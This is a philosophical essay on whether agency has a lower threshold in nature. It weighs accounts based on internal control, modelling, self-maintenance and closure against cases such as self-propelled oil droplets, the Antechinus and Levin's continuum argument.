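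The comparison gives less support to the claim that biology needs the concept of agency. Viscosity appears in equations that predict how fast honey will run down a slope, but Fulda offers no comparable equations for goals, repertoires and affordances. DiFrisco and Gawne make a broader version of this complaint in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*. Henry Potter, who has worked on the problem with Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that researchers could best turn agency into a scientific concept by developing ways to measure its different dimensions.

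### Control from within

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, look inside the system for a hierarchy of control. Their account builds on a theory of goal-directedness in which a larger structure, which they call a field, guides a smaller thing within it. A dung beetle, for example, walks away from a dung pile so that other beetles will not steal its ball, and it keeps its direction by the polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view overhead, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. The beetle needs its brain and legs to use the light, but someone who knew everything about its brain and nothing about the sky could not predict where it would go.

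Babcock and McShea hold that a system has agency to the extent that it contains both a guiding field and the thing that field guides. They accept a rock guided by gravity to the bottom of a well as a minimal case of goal-directedness, but not of agency, because the rock does nothing to direct itself. They also compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries the first one out. The second swims out to escape noisy children, and a large pattern of brain activity, corresponding to her wish for quiet, directs smaller motor centres, which direct her muscles.

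They use "control" to mean that changes in one thing reliably show up as changes in another. They take this definition from Dennett, who used it to distinguish control from determinism. The force and angle of a person's throw may determine exactly how dice land, but the person has no control over the result. A fully determined system can therefore be an agent if the right parts of it control the others.

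On Babcock and McShea's account, agency comes in degrees because internal hierarchies vary in depth and number. A bacterium has a few levels, including its cell wall, cytoplasm and genome. A beetle has many more, with separate systems for steering by the sky, getting around obstacles and detecting smells. Humans have more still, which is why they can thread a needle and a beetle cannot. Babcock and McShea present this as a rough correlation, since a complicated interior makes a high degree of control possible but does not guarantee it.

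Babcock and McShea do not require an agent to be alive or to maintain itself. In their view, a hurricane has some agency once it has formed an eye, because the much larger mass of rotating air directs the eye and the wall around it. By contrast, Barandiaran denies that a tornado is an agent because it cannot counteract changes that would destroy it.

Babcock and McShea claim that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one. Outside, it still runs and tumbles, but only its own internal structures determine where it goes. Inside, the gradient partly controls its path. They suspect that Moreno and Mossio would not count the aimless swimming as agency at all, because it does nothing to maintain the cell. Babcock and McShea admit that the freer bacterium will starve and that their account removes some of the normative content from agency, and they regard this as an advantage.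 They argue that organisms do best when they give up part of their agency and let the environment guide them.

That position is consistent, but without norms it is hard to explain why a Parkinson's tremor is not an action. The tremor starts in the brain and drives the muscles, so it looks like one internal structure controlling another. Babcock and McShea could answer that the tremor interferes with other internal fields, such as the person's wish to keep still, and so reduces her overall control. This seems right, but it assumes that the wish counts as her own control more than the tremor does, and counting levels of hierarchy does not explain why.

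They are not quite consistent about where agency stops. They write that a falling rock is not agential, but also that its agency is negligible, which could mean it has a little. The first description fits their theory better, since they say the rock "controls no part of itself". On that reading, agency requires at least one internal structure that guides another. The limit blurs where it is unclear what counts as internal. For example, in some insect colonies, the colony may be the agent for many kinds of behaviour, and each insect mainly a part of it.

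### Agents that model their surroundings

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Ali Barzegar, Emilia Margoni and Daniele Oriti set a lower requirement. An agent must form a model of its environment and use it in later interactions. At its simplest, a model sorts incoming information into categories. Formally, it is a set of elements with relations between them. An agent is more complex when its model is more complex, and a researcher can estimate the model's complexity by counting the elements, then the relations between pairs, then those among three elements, and so on.

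They describe several stages, adapted from a scheme by the physicist Hans Briegel. The simplest agents only sort what they receive. In more complex agents, the models feed back into one another. At a higher stage, an agent also draws on its own history, weighting stored patterns differently when it selects a response. The most complex agents can put together patterns they have never experienced and use them to simulate what might happen next.

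A system needs at least two degrees of freedom that interact in the right way to form even the simplest model. Barzegar and colleagues say that four electrons could have enough structure. They allow that a single electron might also qualify if it could sort its interactions by its position and spin, though they concede that this is counterintuitive. Elsewhere they say that an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because on their view whether something has parts depends on the theory that describes it. An atom can be an agent in a theory that treats it as a collection of particles, but not in one that treats it as a single unit. This makes their account less realist than Fulda's or Babcock and McShea's.

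It does have a lower limit, which they call an "agency threshold". A system falls below this threshold if a theory treats the system as having no parts, if it interacts with its surroundings but lacks the internal structure to organise what it receives, or if it is very complex but does not interact with anything. They reject the physicist Carlo Rovelli's broader view, on which any interacting system can be an agent, because "agency" would then mean no more than "interaction".

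The definition seems to admit the thermostat, which sorts temperatures into those above and below its setting and acts on the result. It probably also admits the spam filter that Barzegar and colleagues discuss, which uses the words in past emails to estimate whether a new one is spam. They deny that the filter is a Bayesian agent, one that holds degrees of belief and revises them in light of evidence, because it calculates probabilities without believing anything. But their minimal definition does not require belief.

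They describe the account of Barandiaran and colleagues as very close to theirs, and suggest combining the two in a hierarchy of systems, autonomous systems and agents. The three conditions would pick out the autonomous systems, and modelling would pick out the agents among them. This conflicts with what they say about electrons. An electron does not sustain itself through a network of processes, so it would not count as an autonomous system and therefore could not be an agent.

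The word "model" raises a more basic difficulty. If sorting information just means responding differently to different inputs, many physical systems do it, and the account ends up close to Rovelli's. Barzegar and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the agent to use its model. They argue that a model represents the environment because the agent acts on the model, and that this use gives the agent a minimal kind of norm. But a dented ball rolls differently because of an earlier collision, and nobody would say that it uses the dent. To distinguish the electron from the ball, Barzegar and colleagues would have to explain what using a model involves without relying on the idea of an agent.

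### The intelligent agent of AI

Samir Okasha asks which existing concept of an agent biologists could have in mind. According to a critical review of the debate by the philosopher Lenny Moss, Okasha distinguishes four. The weakest covers anything that acts instead of being acted upon, and the strongest covers only those who act on intentions. The two in between are the "rational agent" of economics, whose choices maximise some quantity, and the "intelligent agent" of AI, which responds flexibly to its environment.

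Okasha thinks that the intelligent agent concept best matches the view that organisms really are agents. The weakest concept of agency includes a beating heart and perhaps, as Moss notes, a river carving a valley, while the strongest excludes bacteria. The economic concept is about choice, but most defenders of biological agency emphasise flexible, goal-directed behaviour, such as a plant growing towards light. The intelligent agent concept captures that behaviour.

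This concept comes from the same tradition as Russell and Norvig's definition and is similarly broad. It requires a system's behaviour to change with what the system senses, so a clock that keeps time regardless of its surroundings does not qualify. Thermostats, single cells within a body and the immune system all do. Okasha concludes that the concept fails to single out organisms because it does not require autonomy, which is central to Moreno and Mossio's account.

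Moss questions the assumption behind this conclusion, that agency must be whatever makes organisms special. This assumption rules out agency elsewhere in nature before anyone has investigated it. An organism's agency might be one form of something more general, which researchers would need to understand first. The objection is fair, but it shows only that including thermostats does not by itself make a definition of agency wrong. Whether thermostats are agents remains a separate question.

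Moss suggests looking for the beginnings of norms below the level of life, in how molecules cooperate. For example, some chemical mixtures organise themselves into regular patterns when far from equilibrium. If norms began there, normativity would have a gradual origin, and theorists would not have to explain how it arose from nothing. However, a system can fail to meet a norm, and it is hard to say what would count as failure for the molecules in such a mixture.

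Okasha is not committed to the view he tries to clarify. He told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the long-familiar ability of organisms to respond differently in different conditions. The intelligent agent is therefore his best candidate for what other people mean by "agency".

| Account | What an agent must do | What it admits that the three conditions exclude | Is there a lower limit? |
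|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Reach goals robustly by drawing on a repertoire in response to affordances | Apparently, pursuit that serves a larger system, such as a neutrophil's hunt | Yes, but it is blurred |
| Internal control | Direct some of its own parts through larger internal structures | Hurricanes | Yes, on the most consistent reading, though it blurs where a system's boundary is unclear |
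| Modelling | Sort information about its surroundings and use the result later | Thermostats, and possibly a single electron | Yes, but where it falls depends on which theory describes the system |
| Intelligent agent | Sense its surroundings and respond flexibly | Thermostats | Yes, it excludes systems whose behaviour never changes with what they sense |

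## Do the conditions pick out the right systems?

A threshold for agency can include things that do not act or exclude things that do. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tested their conditions on cases that most people agree about, such as a tremor or a kitten being warmed. Chemical systems that look alive but are not, and living things that act in ways that kill them, are harder cases for these conditions.

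### Oil droplets that swim

Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues (2007), in *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil−Water Interface*, found that droplets of nitrobenzene oil containing oleic anhydride, a fatty acid precursor, propelled themselves through strongly alkaline water. At the droplet's surface, the precursor reacts with the water to form soap-like molecules, which change the surface tension. If the reaction runs slightly faster on one side, the tension becomes uneven and the surface starts to flow. This Marangoni flow drags nearby water with it and pushes the droplet towards the side where the reaction is faster. The droplet moves away from its waste, and it moves towards more alkaline water much as a bacterium moves towards higher concentrations of sugar.

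Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, describes later droplets that do more. Some find their way through a maze, and others pick the steeper of two salt gradients, carry a chemical cargo and release it. When two small droplets share a dish, they tend to stay close together for the first 20 minutes. Droplets also swim when fuelled by an unpurified "prebiotic soup" made from hydrogen cyanide. Hanczyc has argued that such simple systems could form the basis of cognitive ones.

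The droplet fails the individuality condition. Oil and water do not mix, so it persists without doing anything, even after the chemical reaction on its surface has stopped. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, proposes a different candidate, the combination of this reaction, the flow it causes and the resulting movement. These processes need a steady supply of chemicals, and he argues that they support one another.

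Egbert's own simulations suggest that the droplet's processes depend on one another only weakly. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a process cut off from the rest of the network should tend to run down. In the droplet, the flow depends on the reaction and the movement depends on the flow. Movement can bring the reaction more reactants, but the reaction continued when Egbert held a simulated droplet still.

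Another kind of droplet comes closer to being an individual. *Evolution of Proliferative Model Protocells Highly Responsive to the Environment* (2022) describes chloroform droplets containing a molecule that speeds up the formation of more copies of itself by binding its two precursors and bringing them together. The molecule also stabilises the droplet's surface, which allows the droplet to divide repeatedly. The droplet's chemistry therefore produces a molecule that affects the droplet's own boundary, as a cell's chemistry does. But nothing in this mechanism makes the droplet seek out precursors when they run short, so it is a better candidate for an individual than for an agent.

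Whether a droplet meets the asymmetry condition depends on what drives it. Some droplets have no reaction of their own and move only because an experimenter has set up a gradient. Hanczyc compares their movement to "a ball rolling down a hill", since they stop at the lowest energy state they can reach. The maze-solving droplets belong to this group, so although their behaviour is the most impressive, they are among the weakest candidates for agency. A droplet that carries its own fuel makes its own gradient and can keep moving for minutes or hours. There is a good case that it is the source of its movement, and its movement changes the conditions it will meet next.

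A droplet meets the normativity condition only if its movement serves the system's own continuation. Stafford, in *Researchers have developed a new kind of self-propelling oil droplet*, reports that early self-propelled droplets stopped because they consumed themselves or ran out of onboard fuel. Egbert's first simulations suggest that swimming makes a droplet run out sooner. He put a droplet with a fixed store of precursor near a patch of alkaline water. It swam towards the patch, reacted faster and used up its precursor before it reached the centre. A droplet held in place made the same total amount of product but took longer. The first droplet would therefore have done better not to move, if the standard is how long it lasts.

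Egbert then let the droplet absorb new precursor from the water and placed the richest patches of precursor and alkalinity three millimetres apart. The droplet swam back and forth between them before settling. Near the precursor, alkalinity limited the reaction, so the droplet moved towards the alkaline patch. Near the alkaline patch, precursor limited the reaction, so the droplet moved back. When Egbert made precursor harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to the precursor. Its movement therefore depended on what the reaction lacked, although it had no sensor for either chemical. Egbert calls this "viability-based" self-preservation, because the movement responds to how well the reaction is going and not directly to the surroundings.

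This is a real similarity to a bacterium whose metabolism steers it, but the simulations measure how fast the reaction runs, and a faster reaction does not always last longer. When the droplet could deplete the water around it, it ended up short of precursor and surrounded by water it had already used. Egbert suggests that chemicals might eventually diffuse back and let it start moving again. If so, running out of precursor is more like a robot's battery going flat than like death, because the droplet is still there and the process can restart when supplies return. Chemists have also made droplets that hold a catalyst and take their fuel from outside. These could in principle move indefinitely, but the same doubts about individuality and precariousness apply to them.

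Chemical spots are much harder to exclude than droplets. In one well-known model, two molecules of a substance V turn a molecule of food, U, into a third V. In some circumstances, V gathers into spots that drift towards more food and divide. Unlike a droplet, a spot leaves nothing behind when its food runs out, so it is precarious. A threshold theorist could say that a single self-producing reaction is too little to make an individual, or that the spot does not regulate anything, because it only grows where there is food and fades where there is none. But the second answer requires a distinction between changing the terms of an interaction and merely taking part in it, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this distinction can depend on how someone builds the model.

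### Acts that cost the actor its life

A male *Antechinus*, a small Australian marsupial, mates so frantically in the breeding season that he becomes anaemic, his liver tissue dies and his gut bleeds, and he dies soon afterwards. Males kept away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne use the case in *Biological agency* to show that an observer's sense of what is good for an animal is a poor guide to what is adaptive. The case is also a problem for any account that bases an agent's norms on its continued existence.

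The male finds females, competes for them and mates, and few people would doubt that he is acting. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition requires an action to help maintain the agent, and mating damages him. Under their shorter definition, which requires only a capacity for self-regulation, he can still be an agent in general. But that definition also bases his norms on his own viability, so his mating counts as an error.

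Defenders of the threshold can respond that the self-maintaining unit is sometimes larger than the animal or cell that dies. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her sting in its skin and dies, but she protects her colony. As a human hand forms, cells between the fingers destroy themselves, which separates the fingers. On this response, the bee and the cells contribute to a larger system that continues without them.

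This saves the account only if there is evidence for the larger unit apart from the sacrifice itself. There clearly is such evidence for the body, since its organs keep one another alive. The embryo's cells are therefore not a counterexample, because their deaths are part of how a body regulates itself. The evidence for the bee colony is also good. Workers feed the queen and her young, and the queen lays the eggs that replace the workers. A biologist could establish this without ever seeing a bee sting. The problem is that the colony now becomes the agent of the sting, although the bee finds the intruder and attacks. Barandiaran and colleagues can reduce this problem by allowing agents at several levels, so that the bee is still an agent when she feeds herself.

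No such unit exists for the *Antechinus*. He and his offspring do not sustain one another, because the offspring do nothing to keep him alive. A defender could treat parents and offspring as successive stages of one organisation lasting generations, and say that mating maintains that organisation. But the individuality condition originally required processes that depend on one another, whereas each stage here depends only on the stages before it. Extending the condition to lineages would give the right verdict by stipulation. The same problem arises when a bacterium infected by a virus kills itself before the virus can multiply. Its death protects nearby bacteria, but they may be able to live well without it.

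Ruth Millikan's evolutionary account of norms handles these cases more easily. By that standard, the success of the male's mating depends on whether he fathers young, not on what happens to his body. But on her view, a newly assembled cell has no norms, because it has no ancestry. A theorist could accept both sources of norms, but would then have to give up the idea that all of an agent's norms come from its present organisation.

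### When a hunt fails but the hunter survives

Fulda raises two objections to basing goals on self-maintenance, both directed mainly at Moreno and Mossio. First, Fulda argues that the account leaves out many real goals, since an animal can fail to catch an insect and still survive. He draws this objection from the philosopher Parisa Moosavi, who pointed out in 2019 that a living thing can malfunction and go on existing in a poorer state. Second, he argues that the account counts some effects as goals when they are not. A cell could not keep going without giving off heat, but it does not try to give off heat.

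Adaptivity answers part of this objection, because a missed meal brings the animal closer to starvation. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a threat can also be a tension or imbalance that doesn't endanger the agent directly. By correcting it, the agent avoids worse trouble later. Being slightly too warm fits this description well.

But the reply does not identify what the animal failed to do. Suppose a hungry cheetah chases a gazelle, loses it, and stumbles on a fresh carcass. The cheetah is now better fed, so by the standard of viability the outcome is good. The hunt still failed, because the cheetah was trying to catch the gazelle. When a well-fed house cat misses a mouse, the hunt also fails, but the cat's survival is no less secure. Viability explains why animals need to hunt, but not why a particular hunt succeeds only if the animal catches what it is chasing.

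Norms that arise from habits might fill this gap, since they could give the cat's hunting a standard of its own even when the cat doesn't need food. They would also cover many human pursuits that have nothing to do with staying alive. However, a habit persists because the animal exercises it, and a cat that stalks, pounces and misses has exercised its habit as fully as one that catches the mouse. The miss is a failure by the habit's own standard only if the habit would fade without some successes. That may be true of hunting, but it needs evidence, and the existing models of habits are simulations of simple robots. Habit-based norms also don't cover an animal's first attempt at something, unless the attempt belongs to a wider network of habits. They don't help with the *Antechinus* either, since an act that kills the animal also ends any habits he has.

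Fulda's second objection is about what it means for a goal to require something. Something is causally necessary for survival if the organism would have died without it. A goal requires an action in a different sense, which Fulda, following Aristotle, calls hypothetical necessity. Given the goal and the circumstances, the action is needed to reach the goal, or is at least as good a way as any other. It follows that if the same goal had required a different action, the organism would, other things being equal, have done that instead. It also follows that if the organism had had a different goal, it would have acted differently.

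A bacterium might reach the same sugar by thousands of different sequences of runs and tumbles. None of them is causally necessary for its survival, because another would have worked as well. So causal necessity cannot explain why the actual sequence is appropriate. The success of this sequence also does not show what the bacterium would have done if the sugar had been somewhere else.

This objection works against an account that identifies a goal with whatever effect helps to keep the system in existence. It works less well against Di Paolo's adaptivity, which is a capacity to respond to dangers across a range of circumstances. An adaptive bacterium would go elsewhere if the food were elsewhere, so the "what if" claims are true of it too. Fulda could reply that these claims, rather than self-maintenance, now explain the bacterium's goals. But they are also true of a guided missile, and he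 agrees that a missile's goals are not its own. Self-maintenance still better explains why the bacterium's basic needs belong to it, but to specify its goal at a given moment, a theorist also has to describe how its behaviour would change with its situation.

### Does agency explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biology has no use for a general concept of agency, wherever anyone draws its lower limit. On their view, there are two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other depends on a mind that can represent goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. Once biologists have described both, yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing else that "agency" might name.

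DiFrisco and Gawne's main argument is that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. If a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, an observer could say that it missed its goal, or that dying was the goal. They conclude that a goal explains nothing unless researchers can link it to something detectable other than the outcome, and doubt that anyone can do this without appealing to natural selection.

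DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar argument about choice. *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. Proteins that respond to the two sugars turn a group of genes on or off, and a mathematical model of a system with two stable states describes the switch. A biologist could call this a decision, but heated liquids and some chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns. DiFrisco and Gawne see no way to count the bacterium's switch as agency without counting these too. They also object to saying that an organism "as a whole" causes its behaviour, because no experimenter can disturb the whole without disturbing some of its parts.

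The threshold account has an answer to the problem of hidden goals. It bases norms on the network that keeps an organism going, so death cannot be the organism's goal, however reliably it comes. Egbert also explains that to test whether metabolism guides a bacterium, researchers can check whether mutants that can no longer digest a chemical still swim towards it. Researchers can therefore look for something besides the outcome, and they don't need to know the bacterium's ancestry to detect it.

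DiFrisco and Gawne anticipate part of this answer. They treat work such as Moreno and Mossio's separately because it defines agency by features of cells that biologists can explain without mentioning agency. They consider the word harmless but unnecessary there. This is a more serious challenge to the threshold than the circularity complaint, since someone can accept that self-maintaining organisation is real and still question what is gained by calling it agency.

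The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, answers that the sceptics have made a category error. They treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism and selection, whereas he thinks it is something those explanations should explain. Melting is real even though it happens because the motion of ice's molecules overwhelms the bonds between them. Selection partly explains why animals can see, but a theory of vision still needs optics and neuroscience. Ball says that denying agency because cells and molecules produce it would be like saying that there are no hands, only arrangements of cells.

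Ball also argues that appealing to adaptation predicts too little. Foxes have evolved to chase hares, but a particular fox may not give chase because it is too tired, thinks its chances are poor, or has young to look after. Chasing and not chasing could both be adaptive, so calling the fox's behaviour adaptive does not predict which it will do. Ball wants a theory of how organisms combine such information, set immediate goals and settle conflicts between them. He concedes that some writers on agency claim too much for it, and agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that a whole system's influence on its parts is not mysterious. He also grants that it is reasonable to ask how anyone can identify a goal that an organism never reaches.

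Ball's reply succeeds against the argument that agency cannot be real if mechanisms produce it, but it is less successful against the charge that the concept explains nothing. His comparison with melting has the same weakness as Fulda's comparison with viscosity, because biologists have no measure of agency equivalent to a melting point. Ball himself says in his essay for Quanta Magazine that no proper theory of agency yet exists. His comparison therefore shows what agency could be, but not that the fox, the bacterium and the fern are examples of a single phenomenon that a theory could describe.

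Ball's essay also gives an example from evolution. When animals start eating a new plant or move to a new habitat, they change the selection pressures they face, so a change in behaviour can come before a change in genes. Biologists call this "behavioural drive". Ball takes it to show that agency is already part of evolutionary theory, but a sceptic could reply that biologists discovered and named the effect without needing the word "agency".

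The best case for keeping the concept may come from Egbert's distinction between bacteria that respond to a particular chemical and bacteria that respond to the state of their own metabolism. A bacterium of the second sort can respond appropriately to a food or poison that none of its ancestors met, provided that the substance affects its metabolism. A biologist who knew how its swimming depends on self-maintenance would expect this, but one who knew only that the swimming is an adaptation would not. DiFrisco and Gawne could fairly say that the prediction comes from the mechanism, and that selection explains why the mechanism exists. But the prediction is about a kind of organisation that could occur in very different materials, and the threshold account picks out that kind.

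## Is the cut-off arbitrary?

Self-maintaining organisation could be real and worth studying, and still be an arbitrary place to say that agency begins. Levin thinks that any such place would be arbitrary. He relies on intermediate cases, and his argument has roughly four steps:

1. Evolution and development are gradual, so a series of small changes connects every system with advanced abilities to much simpler ones.
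2. Engineers can build hybrids with any share of living cells and machinery, and so can fill any gap that evolution has left.
3. No small step in such a series can turn a non-agent into an agent.
4. Therefore no line separates agents from non-agents.

Levin describes a series of hybrids between humans and robots. It starts with a human brain with electrodes and a chip that converts its signals into commands for assistive devices, which he calls 95% human and 5% robotic. It ends with a robot that carries cultured human brain cells to help it perform, which is 5% human and 95% robotic. Levin asks how many living cells a robot must contain before it has "true" cognition, and answers that no number would be enough "because there is no such line". Some hybrids already exist. Researchers have connected animal brains to robotic bodies, and a plate of neurons has learned to fly a flight simulator.

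### What small steps can show

The first premise is true, but most of the gradual change it describes happens on one side of the proposed line. A fertilised egg is already a living cell that maintains itself and controls what crosses its membrane, so a threshold theorist can count it as a minimal agent, along with its ancestors back to the earliest cells. The series that crosses the line runs from chemistry to the first cells, where threshold theorists already expect doubtful cases.

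The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Levin does not state separately. He assumes his conclusion when he says that no number of cells is enough because there is no line. But he needs some principle like the third premise, because otherwise many small steps could add up to the difference between an agent and a non-agent.

Philosophers call this pattern of reasoning the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet removing grains one after another eventually leaves no heap. The reasoning works equally well in reverse. Suppose that a robot with no living cells is not an agent, and that replacing one component with living cells can never create agency. Then the person with the chip in her brain is not an agent either. If instead she is an agent and no single replacement can remove agency,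 the robot is an agent too. The steps are equally small in both cases, so we cannot tell from their size which conclusion is right.

Levin thinks the two ends of the continuum differ enormously in degree of agency. But a degree of agency can be zero, so his experiments on cells and tissues matter more to his case than the hybrids do.

A boundary can also be vague without being arbitrary. A three-year-old is not mature and most forty-year-olds are, but nobody becomes mature on a particular day. Levin's comparison is with the legal age of adulthood, a precise and partly arbitrary line that legislators have drawn across this vague boundary. Mass has no such boundary, because every stone and feather has some. On a continuum account, agency is like mass across a very wide range of systems. Doubtful cases do not favour that account over one in which agency has a blurred lower limit, like maturity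 or viscosity.

### What the share of living cells leaves out

The second premise may soon be true for any percentage, but threshold accounts classify a system by whether its processes sustain one another and whether it regulates its interactions accordingly, not by its percentage of living material. A tray of separate yeast cells is almost entirely living material, but the tray is not an agent, even though each cell may be one.

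Two hybrids with the same share of living cells can also differ in organisation. For example, two robots could each be 5% brain cells. In the first, a technician gives the cells the same nutrients whatever the robot does. In the second, the cells must steer the robot to nutrients or die. The second robot comes closer to the threshold because what the cells do affects whether they survive. The robot as a whole still doesn't meet the threshold, because its frame and motors would outlast the cells and nothing in the robot rebuilds those parts. The neurons flying the simulator are like the cells in the first robot if they get nutrients whether or not the plane crashes.

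The person with the chip is a clear case for a different reason. She maintained herself before the operation and would probably continue to if a surgeon removed the chip. Moving from 95% human to 5% human therefore need not steadily reduce what threshold theorists care about.

Levin could restate the argument in terms of organisation. An engineer might replace a living cell's self-maintained parts, one at a time, with parts that a technician maintains. This case is harder for the threshold theorist, who can no longer say that the series measures the wrong thing.

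### How one arrow closes a loop

The best reply is that equally small steps can have very different effects on how a system is organised. Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, show this simply by drawing a system as a set of processes joined by arrows. An arrow from one process to another means that the second would not be happening without the first, and that the two physically interact for some time. A set of processes is closed if each one receives an arrow from a process in the set and sends one to a process in the set. This is close to the clause Barandiaran and colleagues use to identify an autonomous network.

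Consider a simplified cell with four processes. Food uptake supplies its metabolism, metabolism makes building blocks for assembling larger molecules, and assembly provides what the cell needs to repair its membrane:

food uptake → metabolism → assembly → membrane repair

At this stage a technician pumps in the food, so uptake continues whatever happens to the membrane. Now suppose the cell instead takes in food through channels in its own membrane, which fail without repair. This adds a fourth arrow, from membrane repair back to food uptake. The table shows what eventually stops if someone interrupts one process.

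| Interrupted process | What stops with three arrows | What stops with four arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Food uptake | All four processes | All four processes |
| Metabolism | Metabolism, assembly and repair | All four processes |
| Assembly | Assembly and repair | All four processes |
| Membrane repair | Repair only | All four processes |

Adding the fourth arrow is no bigger a step than adding any of the others, but it makes every process depend on every other. This is true whichever arrow comes last, since any three form an open chain and the remaining one closes it. Brown and Vittadello prove more generally that a set is strictly closed (closed, with no smaller closed set inside it) if and only if it forms a single cycle. Part of the proof uses the longest path of arrows in a closed set. The process at the start of this path must receive an arrow from some process. If that process were outside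 the path, the path could have been longer, so it must be on the path, and the arrow completes a loop.

The loop also determines what belongs to the system. If the fourth arrow ran from assembly back to metabolism instead, because assembly produces the enzymes that metabolism needs, those two processes would form a closed loop by themselves. Food uptake would support that loop from outside, and membrane repair would be a by-product.

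The threshold theorist can answer the restated argument. As the engineer replaces parts, at least one loop survives until a replacement breaks the last one. The organisation changes at that step, wherever anyone would prefer to draw a line. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue similarly that we can identify a living system's norms from its organisation "in a non-arbitrary way".

However, closing a loop does not by itself produce an agent. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the transition "from a flame to a cell", but Brown and Vittadello count candles, tornadoes and the water cycle as closed networks of processes, and say that their graphs do not separate living systems from non-living ones. Threshold theorists therefore also require closure of constraints or active regulation. The example shows only that a small step can make a definite difference.

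### When dependence is weak or slow

An arrow is either there or not, but real dependence varies in strength and takes time to show. Brown and Vittadello give the example of a chemical reaction that uses a molecule made by another reaction. If the molecule breaks down quickly, the other reaction has to keep making it, so there is an arrow between the two. If the molecule is stable and the system has a large stock of it, stopping its production may make no difference.

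Suppose production stops and an investigator checks an hour later. If half of the molecules break down every ten minutes, less than 2% are left. If half break down every ten hours, 93% are left, and the reaction that needs them may still be running normally. An investigator who waited 100 hours would find almost none in either case. If an investigator made the molecule slightly more stable in each of a long series of experiments, no single experiment would mark the point at which the arrow disappeared.

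So closure can come in degrees, but something definite can still change along the way. Suppose that in the four-process loop each unit of food uptake supports 0.9 units of metabolism, each unit of metabolism supports 1.2 of assembly, each unit of assembly supports 1.1 of repair, and each unit of repair supports 0.8 of uptake in the next round. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any loop of this kind. Their product is about 0.95, so each round is slightly weaker than the last, and after 50 rounds only about 8% of the original activity remains. If the last number is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the product is about 1.07 and the activity grows until something else limits it. The break-even value for the last number is about 0.84. All four arrows are present in both cases and their strength can vary smoothly, but the loop cannot sustain itself below the break-even value.

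Outside support can hide the difference. If a technician adds one unit of activity to the weaker loop in every round, the loop settles at about 20 units and looks healthy. An engineer could strengthen the loop while this support continued, then withdraw the support slowly, so that nobody saw a sudden change. Crossing the break-even value still changes what would happen if the support stopped, but an investigator can find that out only by stopping it or by knowing how the loop works.

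The choice of timescale is harder to deal with. A loop whose product is 0.999 loses only about 5% of its activity in 50 rounds, so over a short period it looks almost the same as one that sustains itself. Every organism also dies eventually, so a theorist has to say how long a system must last to count as self-sustaining. One reasonable answer is to compare the system's lifetime with that of its parts. If its molecules last for hours and its organisation lasts for weeks, something must be replacing the molecules. The standard then depends on the system rather than on how long an investigator chooses to observe it, although cases where the two lifetimes are similar remain borderline.

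Levin could say that the weaker loop resists decay to some degree, and that a loop of 0.95 resists it better than a loop of 0.5. A threshold theorist could say, also without miscalculating, that both loops are failing at different speeds.

### The modeller's choices

Interactional asymmetry is harder to locate than closure. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is "often a matter of choice for the modeler" whether a change counts as a system modulating its interaction or as ordinary coupling between variables.

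The bacterium shows why. One modeller might treat the direction in which its flagella turn as a condition that the cell alters, while another might include it among the variables that describe the cell's state. In the second model, the flagella and the water affect each other, and the equations no longer contain any condition that the cell alone controls. Both models could predict the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as a diver's relation to the edge of a cliff, resist this treatment, but they do not say that all do.

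This matters because they want a definition that applies "almost automatically". Anyone who must first decide what is a variable and what is a condition has already settled part of the answer. They suggest several repairs, including comparing the complexity of the mechanism that produces the behaviour with that of the interaction, but they find it more promising to connect asymmetry with norms. On that approach, the rotation of the flagella could count as something the cell regulates because it changes with the state of the cell's metabolism, whether a modeller listed it as a variable or a condition.

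*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes much further and argues that every condition for agency requires an arbitrary commitment. To decide where an agent ends, for example, an observer has to decide whether a stick is part of the person using it to feel her way. To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, the observer has to choose which causal variables to include. Goals are even less settled, because every pattern of outputs is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if adapting only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule to change.

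The argument about goals is good against anyone who relies on behaviour alone, and the paper is explicitly about systems that an observer describes by their inputs and outputs. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, look inside the system. The rock has no network of processes that would run down if it failed to convince anyone, and the stick would last just as well if it were stored away. Barandiaran and colleagues can therefore explain why one goal or boundary is better than another, although an investigator still has to choose what to examine first. The paper's argument is much stronger on the source of action, where Barandiaran and colleagues have conceded a similar point.

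Closure also depends partly on such choices. Brown and Vittadello describe three chemical reactions that form no loop when each counts as a separate process, but form one when two of them count as a single process. The same can happen in the simplified cell. With only three arrows, the four processes form an open chain. Grouping food uptake and membrane repair as "activity at the cell surface" makes the chain start and end at the same process, so it appears to be a loop.

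Brown and Vittadello welcome this as a way to compare perspectives, and they add that whether an arrow is correct depends on experiments, not on a scientist's whim. Their mathematics also provides a test for the false loop. They say that a simplified description "reflects" closure if every loop in it corresponds to a loop in the more detailed one. The grouped description fails this test because the detailed chain has no loop. An experimenter would reach the same conclusion by stopping only the repair and seeing that food still comes in. A still more detailed description might reveal new loops, so the conclusion can change as people learn more, as with most scientific claims.

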